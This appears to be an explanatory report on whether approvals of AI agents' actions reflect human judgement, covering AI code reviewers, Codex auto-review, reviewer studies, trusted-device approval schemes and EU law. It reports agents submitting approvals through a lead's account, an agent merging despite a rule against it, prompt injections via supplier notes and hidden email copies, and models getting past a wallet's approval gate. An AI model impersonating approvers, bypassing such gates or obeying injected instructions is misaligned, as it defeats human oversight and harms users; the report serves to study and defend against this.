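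The audit covers three people at one company, and the period in which the rule held throughout lasted only two weeks. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record, managed the two engineers who answered the questions, and used Claude to help with the analysis and writing. The transcripts came only from the lead's computer, so Manji could not check whether agents had also submitted the engineers' approvals. No outside auditor has assessed the evidence.

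For these reasons, 27% is a poor guide to how common the practice is elsewhere. The more important result is that GitHub's record looks the same whether a person or an agent decided, and one well-documented case is enough to show this. Manji also had little to gain from exposing a weakness in controls that the company was about to show an auditor.

Manji mainly recommends giving agents their own identities and letting only people's approvals satisfy the review rule. Separate identities are not enough because, on GitHub, an agent that has permission to open a pull request can also review one, so it could still satisfy a rule that accepts any reviewer's approval. A team can prevent this by naming people as the owners of the code and requiring an owner's approval. Agents can then comment on a change, but their approval does not count. Manji also wants only people to be able to change the rule's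 settings.

The team should also record who decided. A record written by an agent proves little, because the agent can write that the lead agreed whether or not the lead did. The decision has to come through a channel the agent cannot use, which some devices now offer. Manji had not tested most of these recommendations. Three days after the study period ended, agents were still using the lead's account, although Bashi AI planned to separate them before the audit and to disclose the agent-submitted approvals.

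### Approvals that carry the AI's own name

An agent's approval need not mislead anyone if the record shows that an agent gave it. Several large software projects now work this way, a considerable change from 2008, when GitHub introduced the pull request. At that time, the merge button stayed inactive until another developer had approved, according to GitHub's 2025 article *Code review in the age of AI*. In the same article, GitHub promised that developers "will always make the final decision" about merging.

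In September 2026 GitHub began to let Copilot, its AI assistant, submit approvals that count toward the number a project requires. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) says that administrators must turn this feature on. By default, Copilot only gives an opinion on whether a change is ready, which has no effect on the approval requirement. Administrators can control the feature for a whole enterprise, an organisation or a single project, and can limit Copilot to certain files. If someone adds new commits after Copilot approves a change, GitHub cancels the approval, as it would a person's.

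A project that requires one approval can therefore accept a change that no second person has read. Anyone who opens the pull request can see that Copilot approved it, but a summary stating that every change received its required approval would hide this. A company that uses the feature should report human and AI approvals separately.

GitHub is stricter about code that Copilot's coding agent writes. Under a rule that Manji cites, the person who asked for the work cannot supply a required approval for it. This makes sense because the requester is close to being the author, and separation of duties requires someone else to approve the work. GitHub can apply the rule because it knows that its agent wrote the code and who asked for it. It had no such information at Bashi AI, where agents worked through people's accounts.

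A few days before introducing the approval feature, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to changes written by bots, including Copilot's own agent. Unless a project's rules prevent it, the same product might then write a change and approve it. The record would accurately show who wrote and who approved the change, but the review would be less useful if both agents tended to make the same mistakes.

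Meta has moved in the same direction. Meta (2022) stated that all its engineers' changes must be reviewed "without exception". By 2026 its reviewers could not keep up. Udmalpet, Xia and colleagues (2026) report that the amount of code in a typical change more than doubled in a year while the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, with agents responsible for over 80% of the growth. Together, those figures suggest there was about three times as much code to review per developer. Meta now uses a system called RADAR, which applies safety checks, a risk score and a language-model review, then accepts low-risk changes automatically.

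PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has adopted an open-source system called GreenLight, which lets an AI reviewer approve changes from the project's own maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). The plan behind it (PyTorch, 2026) limited these approvals to maintainers who could already approve changes to the same files, and was meant to leave the standard for accepting code unchanged. It also asks authors who use an agent instead of typing code to read every line and answer reviewers' questions themselves. The process still includes a person's attention, but from the author instead of a second reader.

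Relying on an AI reviewer's approval depends on trusting the author, and the software can identify the author only by account. Suppose a maintainer's agent opens a change through the maintainer's login and the AI reviewer approves it. The project would then have accepted code because it trusts a maintainer who may not have seen it. Labelling the reviewer as an AI does not help if nobody can tell whether the author was the maintainer or the agent.

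### Approval fatigue and the case for AI reviewers

People get tired of approving things. An agent that works for hours may need permission for hundreds of small steps, such as downloading a file or running a script, and hardly any of them are dangerous.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's solution. Its coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit certain files and run commands. Codex must ask for approval to do anything outside the sandbox. In Auto-review mode, a second agent weighs the request against the user's instructions and the possible harm, then decides and gives its reasons. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

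OpenAI illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from its own use of Codex. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and need no approval. The other 720 go to the reviewing agent, which approves 713 and denies 7. After four of the denials, Codex finds a safer way to continue, and after the other three, it stops to ask the user.

The manual mode would have interrupted a person 720 times. That person would have seen about 100 acceptable requests for each one the reviewing agent refused, and few people would examine the hundredth request as closely as the first. Trębacz and colleagues report that some users turn off the sandbox's restrictions entirely, some grant far too broad permissions, and some approve commands they don't understand. A person who gets three questions instead of 720 is much more likely to think about each one.

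OpenAI's evidence that the reviewing agent is good enough has some weaknesses. The agent approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's own staff had approved. This shows that it seldom blocks requests that staff would allow, but if staff had mistakenly approved a dangerous request, the test would have counted the agent's approval of it as correct. Dangerous requests are rare in real use, so the safety tests relied largely on artificial ones. The agent refused 90.3% of cases in which Codex went too far on its own and 99.3% of the main cases in which hidden instructions had misled Codex.

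Trębacz and colleagues say that testers still misled the reviewer, and that it offers no protection against a model that conceals its intentions. The April results may understate what such systems can do now, because the April version ran on GPT-5.4 and more powerful models did better in OpenAI's tests.

Speed is the other argument for AI approval. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026), in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, report that Vercel, the web-hosting company, used to require a person to approve each of the roughly 400 changes its main codebase receives every week. After an agent took over the low-risk ones, the average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9. This should free some of the reviewers' time for the changes that need it. At Intercom, any engineer can still ask for a human review of any change. The companies reporting these successes built the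 systems themselves, and some also sell AI reviewers. In November Anthropic launched a test version of Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests, according to Smith (2026), in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*.

### Why some approvals may need to stay human

An approval can indicate that someone checked the work and commit someone to accepting the result. An AI reviewer can check the work, and on routine changes it may do so better than a tired colleague. However, it cannot be answerable for the result in the way an employee or a company director can, so a person or an organisation has to accept responsibility for letting it approve.

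*Only the Human Merges* (Grazier, 2026) describes a project built on this distinction. Grazier is the only person working on Whelk, a software product that had 2,364 commits in its first 108 days, 1,551 of which named a model as co-author. A panel of agents reviews every change and may report problems, but only Grazier can decide that a problem is acceptable or approve the change.

At first this rule was only a written instruction, and on 24 September an agent merged a change anyway. Four days later Grazier enforced it with a server permission, and no agent merged anything in the following seven weeks. Similarly, of the 45 standing corrections Manji gave agents, 35 existed only as written instructions and three had full technical enforcement. A team that requires a human decision should therefore build the requirement into the gate.

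This arrangement limits the project to the speed at which Grazier can read. Grazier thinks this is right for software that holds people's private data, but it would be hard to justify for a spelling correction on a marketing page. The arrangement also provides no separation of duties, because it ensures that one person made the decision but no second person checks it.

Another argument for human reviewers is that they know things that are not in the change itself. At Bashi AI, one engineer ran a test five times and it failed three times, although it had passed in the automated system. Both engineers told Manji that review mattered most when they compared a change with something outside it, such as real data. This supports using independent evidence more than it supports using human reviewers, because an agent could also run a test five times. A person may still be more likely to know which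 figure a client will care about.

Agent-written code also tends to look better than it is. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* cites January 2026 research that found more repetition and technical debt in agent-written code than in code written by people. It says developers have probably approved some of this code without noticing. Agent-written code therefore calls for careful review, which it doesn't get from a person who clicks "approve" because it looks tidy.

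### Whether a person's approval reflects judgement

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people check an agent's work. Each of 36 participants used a coding agent on six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks. The researchers had told all participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

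One task was to calculate a customer's balance, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but testing one charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far the checking got:

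| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required check | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Understood what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. Nearly everyone did something that would look like diligence in a log, such as running the code or asking the agent to check its work. The largest drop-off was between checking something and checking the right thing. In five tasks, the participant had proof of the defect on the screen and did not recognise it.

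Time spent on a task was a better sign of whether people caught the defect than their activity was. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Part of that gap may be the time it takes to fix a defect after finding it, so a slow approval doesn't prove that the review was careful. Those who caught defects also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading. Judging reviewers by their clicks and keystrokes could therefore favour those who miss defects.

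Attention also seemed to fade quickly after a success. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is suggestive rather than conclusive, but it fits how people describe approval fatigue. When an agent is nearly always right, its reviewer will nearly always have just seen it succeed, as the second group had.

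The 39% figure gives a rough idea of how much an approval can prove. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes contain a silent defect, and reviewers catch 39 of them while approving all the sound changes. They approve 961 changes, of which 61 are defective. An approved change then has about a 6.3% chance of being defective, compared with 10% before review, so approval is useful but far short of a guarantee.

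Real reviewers might do better or worse. The researchers planted the defects, and the share that participants fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. Most participants were intermediate programmers. The seven advanced ones fixed 57% of their silent defects, while the six beginners fixed 17%. The share fixed also rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first three solutions did. Feedback may explain the improvement, although practice and differences between the tasks could also have contributed. Professionals who know their code well would have advantages that nobody in the study had, but they would also have many more changes to review.

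In Wu and colleagues' survey of the smaller permissions that agents request while they work, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The most common type was access to the internet or other outside services (36%), but 21% did this even for reading passwords and other sensitive files. The overall rate was only slightly lower among developers who carefully reviewed the code that agents wrote (61%) than among the others (67%). A team therefore cannot assume that its most careful code reviewers also read permission requests carefully.

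Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers review actions more closely either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. People who give agents more freedom may also hear about more incidents, so the difference does not show that awareness makes people careless. All of the answers were self-reported, and the sample was not representative. The researchers discarded 380 of 583 responses, mostly because they were completed suspiciously fast. In five of the discarded responses, the respondent identified itself as a bot or language model.

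*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if a reviewer approves everything as a formality, the agent has more freedom in practice than the organisation's policy allows. It recommends measuring how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends planting proposals that look harmless but contain a serious error, with a safeguard that stops them from taking effect if approved.

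The planted errors are important because a rejection rate is hard to interpret. Suppose Marta, the purchasing manager, reviews 500 quotes that her agent wants to accept and rejects five. If those were the only bad ones, she did her job perfectly, but if 25 were bad, she missed at least 20. Her company can't tell from the number of rejections which of these happened. If it plants 20 bad quotes and she catches eight, it can estimate that she catches about 40% of them, though with so few trials the true rate could easily be 20% or 60%.

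Such a test has to be rare and unannounced, or Marta will be more careful during it than she usually is. It also assumes that Marta answers the requests herself. If she has let an agent handle them through her account, the test measures how well the agent spots bad quotes, and a perfect score would not show that she had read any of them.

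## How can a service know that a person gave the approval?

Suppose Marta's agent asks her company's bank to pay a supplier $4,800, and the bank requires her approval first. The bank has to distinguish Marta's approval from one the agent supplied, even if the agent controls her computer. Most agents never take over a whole computer, but an agent in her browser can already use her logged-in sessions, and hidden instructions on a web page could make it act against her. The bank can't see how far the agent's access goes, so it has to plan for the worst case.

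The most promising answer is to require approval on a separate device that the agent can't operate. This can give the bank good evidence that somebody physically approved this particular payment, evidence that Bashi AI's records lacked. However, the device has to meet strict conditions, and most common approval methods don't meet them.

### What a passkey reports

A passkey or security key looks like a solution because it normally requires a physical gesture. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the web standard behind passkeys, calls whatever holds the key an authenticator. The service sends a random challenge, and the authenticator signs it along with some data of its own. As Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, explains, these data include two yes-or-no flags:

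- "User presence" means that somebody interacted with the authenticator, typically by touching it.
- "User verification" means that the authenticator also checked who it was, for example with a PIN or a fingerprint.

The flags are only as reliable as the authenticator that sets them. The standard allows an authenticator to be software on an ordinary computer, and if the agent controls that computer, a "yes" is very weak evidence that a person gave the approval. Many passkeys also sync between devices, so the bank may not know which device holds the key. Ganesan recommends approving agents' actions with keys that stay on one device.

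Even an accurate flag doesn't show what the person agreed to. A typical security key has no screen, so the computer has to display the request. If the agent controls the computer, Marta might see a payment of $48 and touch the key, while the key signs an approval for $4,800. W3C treats the gesture as consent, but its definition of consent includes reading what one is asked. A touch can't show that Marta read the request the key signed.

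### Why the agent's computer can't carry the whole exchange

Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026), in *I-HITL*, ask what it would take to close these gaps. The name stands for "inalienable human-in-the-loop", an approval step that an agent cannot take over. Their basic model has three parties: a person, a computer that the agent controls, and an honest service that carries out exactly what it believes the person approved. A successful scheme needs two properties:

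- **Completeness.** If everyone follows the scheme and the person approves a request, the service accepts the approval.
- **Approval-binding.** The service accepts an approval only if the person was shown that exact request and approved it.

A bank can easily satisfy either property alone, completeness by accepting everything or approval-binding by refusing everything. Completeness covers only exchanges that nobody disrupts, because an agent that controls the computer can always block messages. Genuine approvals may therefore still get lost, but the aim is to prevent false ones.

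No scheme has both properties if every message between Marta and the bank passes through the agent's computer. Any scheme specifies how Marta should reply when she approves. The agent sees everything she would see, so it can work out that reply and send it without showing her the request. The bank then receives the same message Marta would have sent. Completeness requires the bank to accept her genuine approval, so it must also accept the identical false one.

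This would be true even if Marta could do cryptography in her head, because she and the bank don't start with a secret that is hidden from the agent. They can't create one through the computer, since the agent would see her set it up. They could agree on one at a bank branch, but the branch would be a trusted party outside the agent's control, and the basic model has no such party. Clearer prompts and better agent instructions may reduce mistakes, but they don't affect the proof.

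Existing gates can also fail in practice. When Breckenridge and colleagues tested one on a commercial wallet for agents, nine of ten AI models got past it without the user's approval in at least one of 20 runs.

### What a trusted device must be able to do

The remedy is to add a device that the agent doesn't control, such as a phone or a hardware token, which can keep secrets and sign messages. That is necessary but not sufficient, because the agent may still be able to interfere between Marta and the device, or between the device and the bank. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that a scheme with both properties exists exactly when each link has at least one of two protections:

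| Link | Protection in one direction | Protection in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Marta and the device | The device can show her something that the agent can't read | She can enter something that the agent can't forge |
| The device and the bank | The bank can send the device something that the agent can't read | The device can send the bank something that the agent can't forge |

If Marta's link has neither protection, the agent can impersonate her to the device. If the bank's link has neither, the agent can run an imitation of the device, which the bank will enrol.

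One protection per link is enough because the scheme can use whichever is available. If Marta has an input that the agent can't forge, she confirms the payment on the device, and the device signs it. If she has only a screen that the agent can't read, the device shows her the payment with a fresh code. She types the code into her computer, and the device signs once it gets the code back. The agent sees the code once she types it, but the code works only for the payment shown with it.

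A device with only a button also needs a screen that the agent can't fake, because pressing the button shows that Marta agreed but not what she agreed to. With a trusted keypad, she could instead type in the payee and amount herself.

### Attestation and people who want to delegate

The bank can't see whether a key is in Marta's phone or in a file that the agent created. With attestation, the device gives the bank signed evidence of how it made and stores the key. The bank can trace the signature to a certificate from the maker of the device or its operating system. Without attestation, the bank can't rely on the key's link to the device, however good the device is.

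Attestation can also show whether the owner can copy the key out of the device. This matters mainly if Marta would rather let the agent handle her approvals, because she is busy or wants to be able to blame the agent later. If she can copy the key, she can give it to the agent, and the bank won't be able to tell the agent's approvals from hers.

Breckenridge and colleagues therefore define a strong version of their guarantee, which holds even when the person wants to delegate. It requires attestation that the key can't leave the device. Marta can still approve payments without reading them, but she has to physically perform each approval and can't plausibly claim that the agent did it without her knowledge. NIST warns that users sometimes collude with attackers and that authentication can do "virtually nothing" to prevent it. The strong version does prevent one form of collusion, handing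 over the key, because the user never has a copy to give.

The table summarises how Breckenridge and colleagues rate some current devices. "Weak" means the guarantee holds only if the person doesn't try to delegate.

| Method | Screen the agent can't fake | Input the agent can't operate | Attested key | Key can't be copied out | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wultra Talisman, a token with a screen and keypad | yes | yes | yes | yes | strong |
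| Ledger hardware wallet with a purpose-built app | yes | yes | yes | yes | strong |
| Ledger wallet using a key from the owner's recovery seed | yes | yes | yes | no | weak |
| Countersign, their phone prototype | yes | yes | yes | yes | strong |
| Security key without a screen | no | yes | yes | yes | none |
| World app | yes | no | yes | yes | none |
| Push-approval app (Duo) | yes | yes | no | yes | none |
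| App that generates login codes | no | no | no | no | none |
| Code sent by text or email | no | no | no | no | none |

The two Ledger rows can describe the same hardware. A recovery seed is a backup secret that lets owners restore their wallets. Anyone who has the seed can recreate the keys elsewhere, which makes delegation possible.

The ratings for Duo and World assume the best where the apps' inner workings aren't public. Duo may already check attestation itself on some phones, but it passes only an "allow" or "deny" to the service. A bank that trusts Duo's checks could therefore do better than Duo's rating in the table. World has a package for approving agents' actions, but it relies on the agent's own description, which the resulting proof doesn't cover.

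### One payment approved on a phone

Countersign uses the security hardware in ordinary Android phones and iPhones. If Marta's bank adopted it, she would first enrol her phone:

1. The bank sends the app a random challenge.
2. The phone creates a signing key in its secure hardware. The private key can't leave the hardware, and each use requires a fingerprint or face match.
3. The app sends the bank the public key and the attestation, tied to the bank's challenge. On Android, the bank can check that the hardware holds the key, that the genuine app created it and that nobody has modified the operating system.

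When the agent later requests the $4,800 payment, the approval works like this:

1. The bank holds the payment and sends the app a description with the payee, the account, the amount and a unique payment number.
2. The app displays the description. On Android it blocks other apps from drawing over the screen and checks that nothing is covering it.
3. Marta reads it and touches the fingerprint sensor, which reports to the secure hardware and not to the app.
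4. The phone signs the exact text on the screen.
5. The bank checks the signature against Marta's enrolled key and its own copy of the text. If both match, it sends the money.

The bank doesn't need a secure way to deliver the description. If the agent changed the amount on the way, Marta would see the changed amount, and her signature wouldn't match the bank's copy. The payment number stops the agent from using one approval for two identical payments.

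The central code is short, at about 800 lines for the service and 150 for each phone app, but the phone has some weak points. Its secure hardware can confirm that a fingerprint matched, but not what was on the screen at the time. The app and the operating system have to link the two. Apple's attestation doesn't show whether someone has removed the iPhone's built-in restrictions, and the bank has to trust the app to have required a fingerprint or face match for the key.

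The evidence also goes out of date. On Android, Countersign requests a new report on the phone's condition with every approval, but the report can miss tampering that happened after the phone last started. On an iPhone, the bank relies on evidence from enrolment, which could be years old.

### What the approval screen must show

A secure device proves only that Marta approved what it showed her. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) argues that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval and the approval covers exactly the action that follows. European payment rules already apply a version of the second condition to remote payments. The payer must see the amount and payee, and changing either invalidates the approval.

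Their design puts a gateway between the agent and the services it uses. The gateway turns each request into a standard description that includes every detail, stores it, and computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail changes. Marta's phone then signs a challenge that is, in simplified form:

challenge = H(digest of the request, approval number, random value)

H is the function that computes fingerprints. After Marta approves, the gateway carries out the stored request once and ignores any new details from the agent. Kodathala and colleagues were able to test this protection in eight approval mechanisms. Three kept the approved action fixed, one did so partly, and four allowed it to change after approval.

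The gateway also writes the approval screen, because an agent's own summary can omit important details. In one test, a user asked an agent to send a report to their boss, and the agent added a hidden copy to another address. Fifteen language models acting as approvers all accepted the request when they saw only the agent's description, but all refused it when they saw the gateway's version, which named both recipients.

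The gateway's screen follows rules that would suit a bank's app too:

- List every recipient and account at the top, not just the first.
- Show each value exactly as the service will use it, and mark any invisible characters.
- Keep names that the agent chose apart from the screen's own labels.
- Put the agent's explanation in a closed box marked as untrusted, or leave it out.

Across 23 harmful requests, the models refused 30% when they saw the agent's description and 98% when they saw the gateway's screen. They also refused 16% of harmless requests with the gateway's screen and none with the agent's description. Most of those refusals happened because the test used placeholder text instead of a real message, and without those refusals the rate would have been about 2%.

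Kodathala and colleagues tested no people, so these figures don't measure how often Marta would notice a hidden recipient. Their simulations suggest that the agent's explanation could undo much of the benefit of the gateway's screen. When a simulated approver believed whatever the agent wrote, 54% of attacks succeeded even with the screen. Removing the explanation cut this to 5%. The language models seemed to read the trusted details and did about equally well with or without the explanation.

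In experiments, a separate phone added no measurable protection over a trusted screen on the agent's own computer. But the agent was never allowed to tamper with that screen, which is the situation the phone is meant for, so the result doesn't contradict Breckenridge and colleagues. The phone also provides a signature that an auditor can check later. None of the ten agent toolkits that Kodathala and colleagues reviewed appeared to produce such a record.

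### When the harm lies in earlier steps

An accurate approval screen can still hide a problem that began several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the approver can recognise the problem only by knowing what is in the file and what the user originally allowed.

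The proposed screen quotes the user's original instruction and shows the exact pending action. It then states the combined result, in this case that the auditor would receive a file drawn from raw invoice rows. Each claim links to the recorded events that support it. The screen also shows where evidence is missing and leaves the decision to the person.

Hossain and colleagues tested four screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each person judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

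| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact action, user's instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised around the result | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Organising them around the result may have helped further. The adjusted improvement over the full log was 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, so the volunteers had more reason to stay alert than someone who sees one bad request a month.

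This screen is hard to combine with a secure phone because a bank knows which payment it is about to make, but not what Marta told her agent or how the agent prepared the invoice. That history is on the agent's side, and a recorder there can be trusted only if the agent can't alter it. Ganesan proposes a separate program that would hold the agent's keys and log every action that uses them. But editing a local file needs no key, so the log would depend on the agent's own software to report how the agent built the auditor's file.

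Ganesan's design, which nobody has fully built, also tries to limit how often the person has to decide. Marta would sign a "mandate" listing the services and actions the agent may use until a set date, and which actions need her fresh approval. Each request would carry one flag for whether the action falls within the mandate and another for whether a person specifically approved it. An auditor could then tell Marta's individual decisions from her general policy.

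Standing permissions make a careless approval more harmful. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, an option to allow similar requests cut one type of attack from 20% to zero for a fairly careful approver, but raised it from 30% to 70% for a careless one.

### What a signed approval still can't show

The signature in Countersign is strong evidence that a person was present, because software can't supply the fingerprint, but weaker evidence that the person made a decision. Breckenridge and colleagues exclude inattention from their guarantee and say that a signed approval is not evidence of "due attention", so approval fatigue remains a problem. Flooding one of Kodathala and colleagues' simulated approvers with requests succeeded 45–60% of the time, even with limits on the number of requests.

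Neither a signature nor a personhood proof shows whether someone was pressured into approving. A bank could add a waiting period or require a second person for large payments, but an approval device can't supply these payment rules.

The signature identifies an enrolled phone, and the bank needs other evidence to link that phone to Marta. It could enrol the phone in person, or during a session that began before the agent had access. If she later hands the phone to a colleague, a fingerprint check on every approval should stop the colleague from approving requests, unless the phone also stores the colleague's fingerprint, as many phones can. The guarantee that a person gave the approval also assumes that agents can't physically operate devices, but a determined owner could arrange for one to do so.

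The expense and work involved depend on what a service already has. A dedicated token is another device to buy, carry and replace. A phone app avoids this for most people, but the service still has to change its systems and decide which actions need approval. Protecting files on Marta's computer would require a separate service there that the agent couldn't reach. Companies are starting to sell approval systems for high-risk actions. IBM, the security-key maker Yubico and the identity company Auth0 announced one in a post co-written by Kaul, a partner at IBM Consulting. If a customer uses a key without a screen, the protection will depend on where the person reads the request.

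Countersign doesn't rely on keeping the screen secret, so a screen reader could in principle read the payment aloud to a blind user. A scheme that relies on a secret code would have to hide the code from other software on the phone, possibly including the screen reader. However, Countersign's fingerprint or face requirement will exclude some people. Letting them type a PIN on the phone's touchscreen would weaken the guarantee, because other software may be able to operate the touchscreen. A token with its own keypad avoids this problem, but its small screen creates other accessibility problems.

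If Marta loses her phone, the bank can't let her restore her key with a password, because an agent that has the password could restore it too. She would have to enrol again, and Countersign doesn't yet include a procedure for this. If the bank instead accepts texted codes whenever a phone is missing, its protection is only as strong as those codes.

Phone-based approval also depends on Google and Apple. If their attestation servers are down, nobody can enrol, and people with older or modified phones may fail the checks. Google used to offer Android Protected Confirmation, in which secure hardware drew the approval screen and signed what it displayed. With it, Countersign would not need to trust the operating system for the display, but Google deprecated it because few developers used it and it was expensive to maintain.

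## What do laws require when they ask for a human?

Most laws that call for a human require that a person be involved, or be able to step in, but don't specify a check to prove it, such as having a bank customer approve a payment on a secure phone. European payment law is the main exception. The table compares six rules using the five facts. None of the laws uses these terms, so the middle column is an interpretation.

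| Rule | Facts it requires about a human | Evidence it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14, in general | Existence of someone able to oversee the system | The system's design and instructions |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5), on biometric matches | Existence, uniqueness, identity and decision, for two people | A log that identifies them, by no set method |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Existence and decision | Whatever convinces a regulator or court |
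| EU payment authentication | Identity and decision, with presence assumed | Two independent kinds of proof, tied to the payee and amount |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | None, since it concerns disclosure of AI | A clear notice |
| California's bot law | None, since it concerns deception by bots | A clear disclosure |

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to over-relying on it, override its output and stop it. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

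Article 14 mostly concerns what human overseers must be able to do. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so an employer could comply even if its overseer never overrode anything.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two natural persons (human beings, not companies) have separately verified and confirmed it. *Article 12*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act's record-keeping rule, requires the system's logs to identify those people.

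Suppose a stadium lawfully uses such a system to find banned fans, and two guards must confirm each match. One guard compares the pictures, but the other has left an agent to confirm matches through his account. The stadium has broken the rule because only one person verified the match, but its log looks complete because it contains both guards' names. The Act requires the names but doesn't specify how the system should establish who confirmed the match.

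EU or national lawmakers can also drop the two-person requirement for police, migration, border and asylum uses if they consider it disproportionate. These are among the uses where a false match could do the most harm.

None of this applies yet. *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the start dates, as amended in July 2026, as 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Regulators could use the delay to specify what a valid confirmation must contain.

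### The right to human intervention

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, an organisation generally may not use solely automated means to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as refusing them a loan. There are exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. The person can then ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

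European regulators have said that human review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 Uber told an Amsterdam appeal court that its staff had reviewed its decisions to block several drivers for suspected fraud, but the court found that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than symbolic. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Britain has since passed a law with a similar test, which treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement".

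The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives a useful description of such involvement, although it concerns a different rule, which exempts AI-generated text from labelling if a person has reviewed it. The guidance defines human review as deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge and judgement, so checking the spelling is not enough.

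These tests require more than a click, but an outsider can seldom tell whether anyone has met them. Suppose Marta, the purchasing manager, applies for a personal loan and the bank's software refuses it. She asks for human intervention and receives a letter signed by a loan officer. If the officer let an agent reconsider the application and send the letter, Marta didn't get the human intervention she was legally entitled to, and she can't tell. The GDPR does at least make the bank responsible for demonstrating that it complied. A regulator could ask how long reviews take and how often officers reverse a refusal, which would be better evidence than a signature.

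### Two proofs for a payment

The EU's second Payment Services Directive is much more precise. Banks must use "strong customer authentication" for most electronic payments that customers initiate, and when customers view their accounts online. The customer has to supply two of three kinds of proof:

- something only they know, such as a password;
- something only they have, such as a phone;
- something they are, such as a fingerprint.

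The proofs must be independent, so that stealing one doesn't give the thief the other. For an online payment, the bank must also tie the approval to the payee and amount.

Even these rules don't guarantee that a person was there. In 2019 the European Banking Authority accepted that a code sent by text message can prove possession of a phone, so an agent that has Marta's password and can read her messages could supply both proofs. Banks may also skip the check for online payments of up to €30, within a running limit of €100 or five payments, so an agent could make several small purchases without being checked.

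The directive's rules on who bears a loss partly make up for this. If Marta denies having authorised a payment, the bank must prove that it authenticated the payment correctly, and its record that someone used her credentials is not necessarily enough to prove that she authorised it. If the bank didn't require strong authentication, she bears no loss unless she acted fraudulently. But customers must take reasonable care of their credentials. The bank might argue that giving her password to an agent was gross negligence, and if that argument succeeded, Marta could have to bear the whole loss.

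### Telling people they are dealing with AI

Other laws instead require disclosure that a system is AI. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, companies that provide interactive AI systems must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The rule covers AI agents that can interact with people, according to *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, an explanation by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. A notice hidden in the terms of use or in metadata doesn't satisfy the rule, and the system must disclose what it is when someone asks.

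An agent's disclosure duty also extends to third parties it encounters. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* reports that the draft guidelines covered them as well as the person who gave the agent instructions. According to the legal publisher Conventus Law, if the provider couldn't tell whether an agent would meet people, the agent had to identify itself wherever such contact was reasonably foreseeable. TrustArc, a privacy software company, says the final guidelines are largely consistent with the draft.

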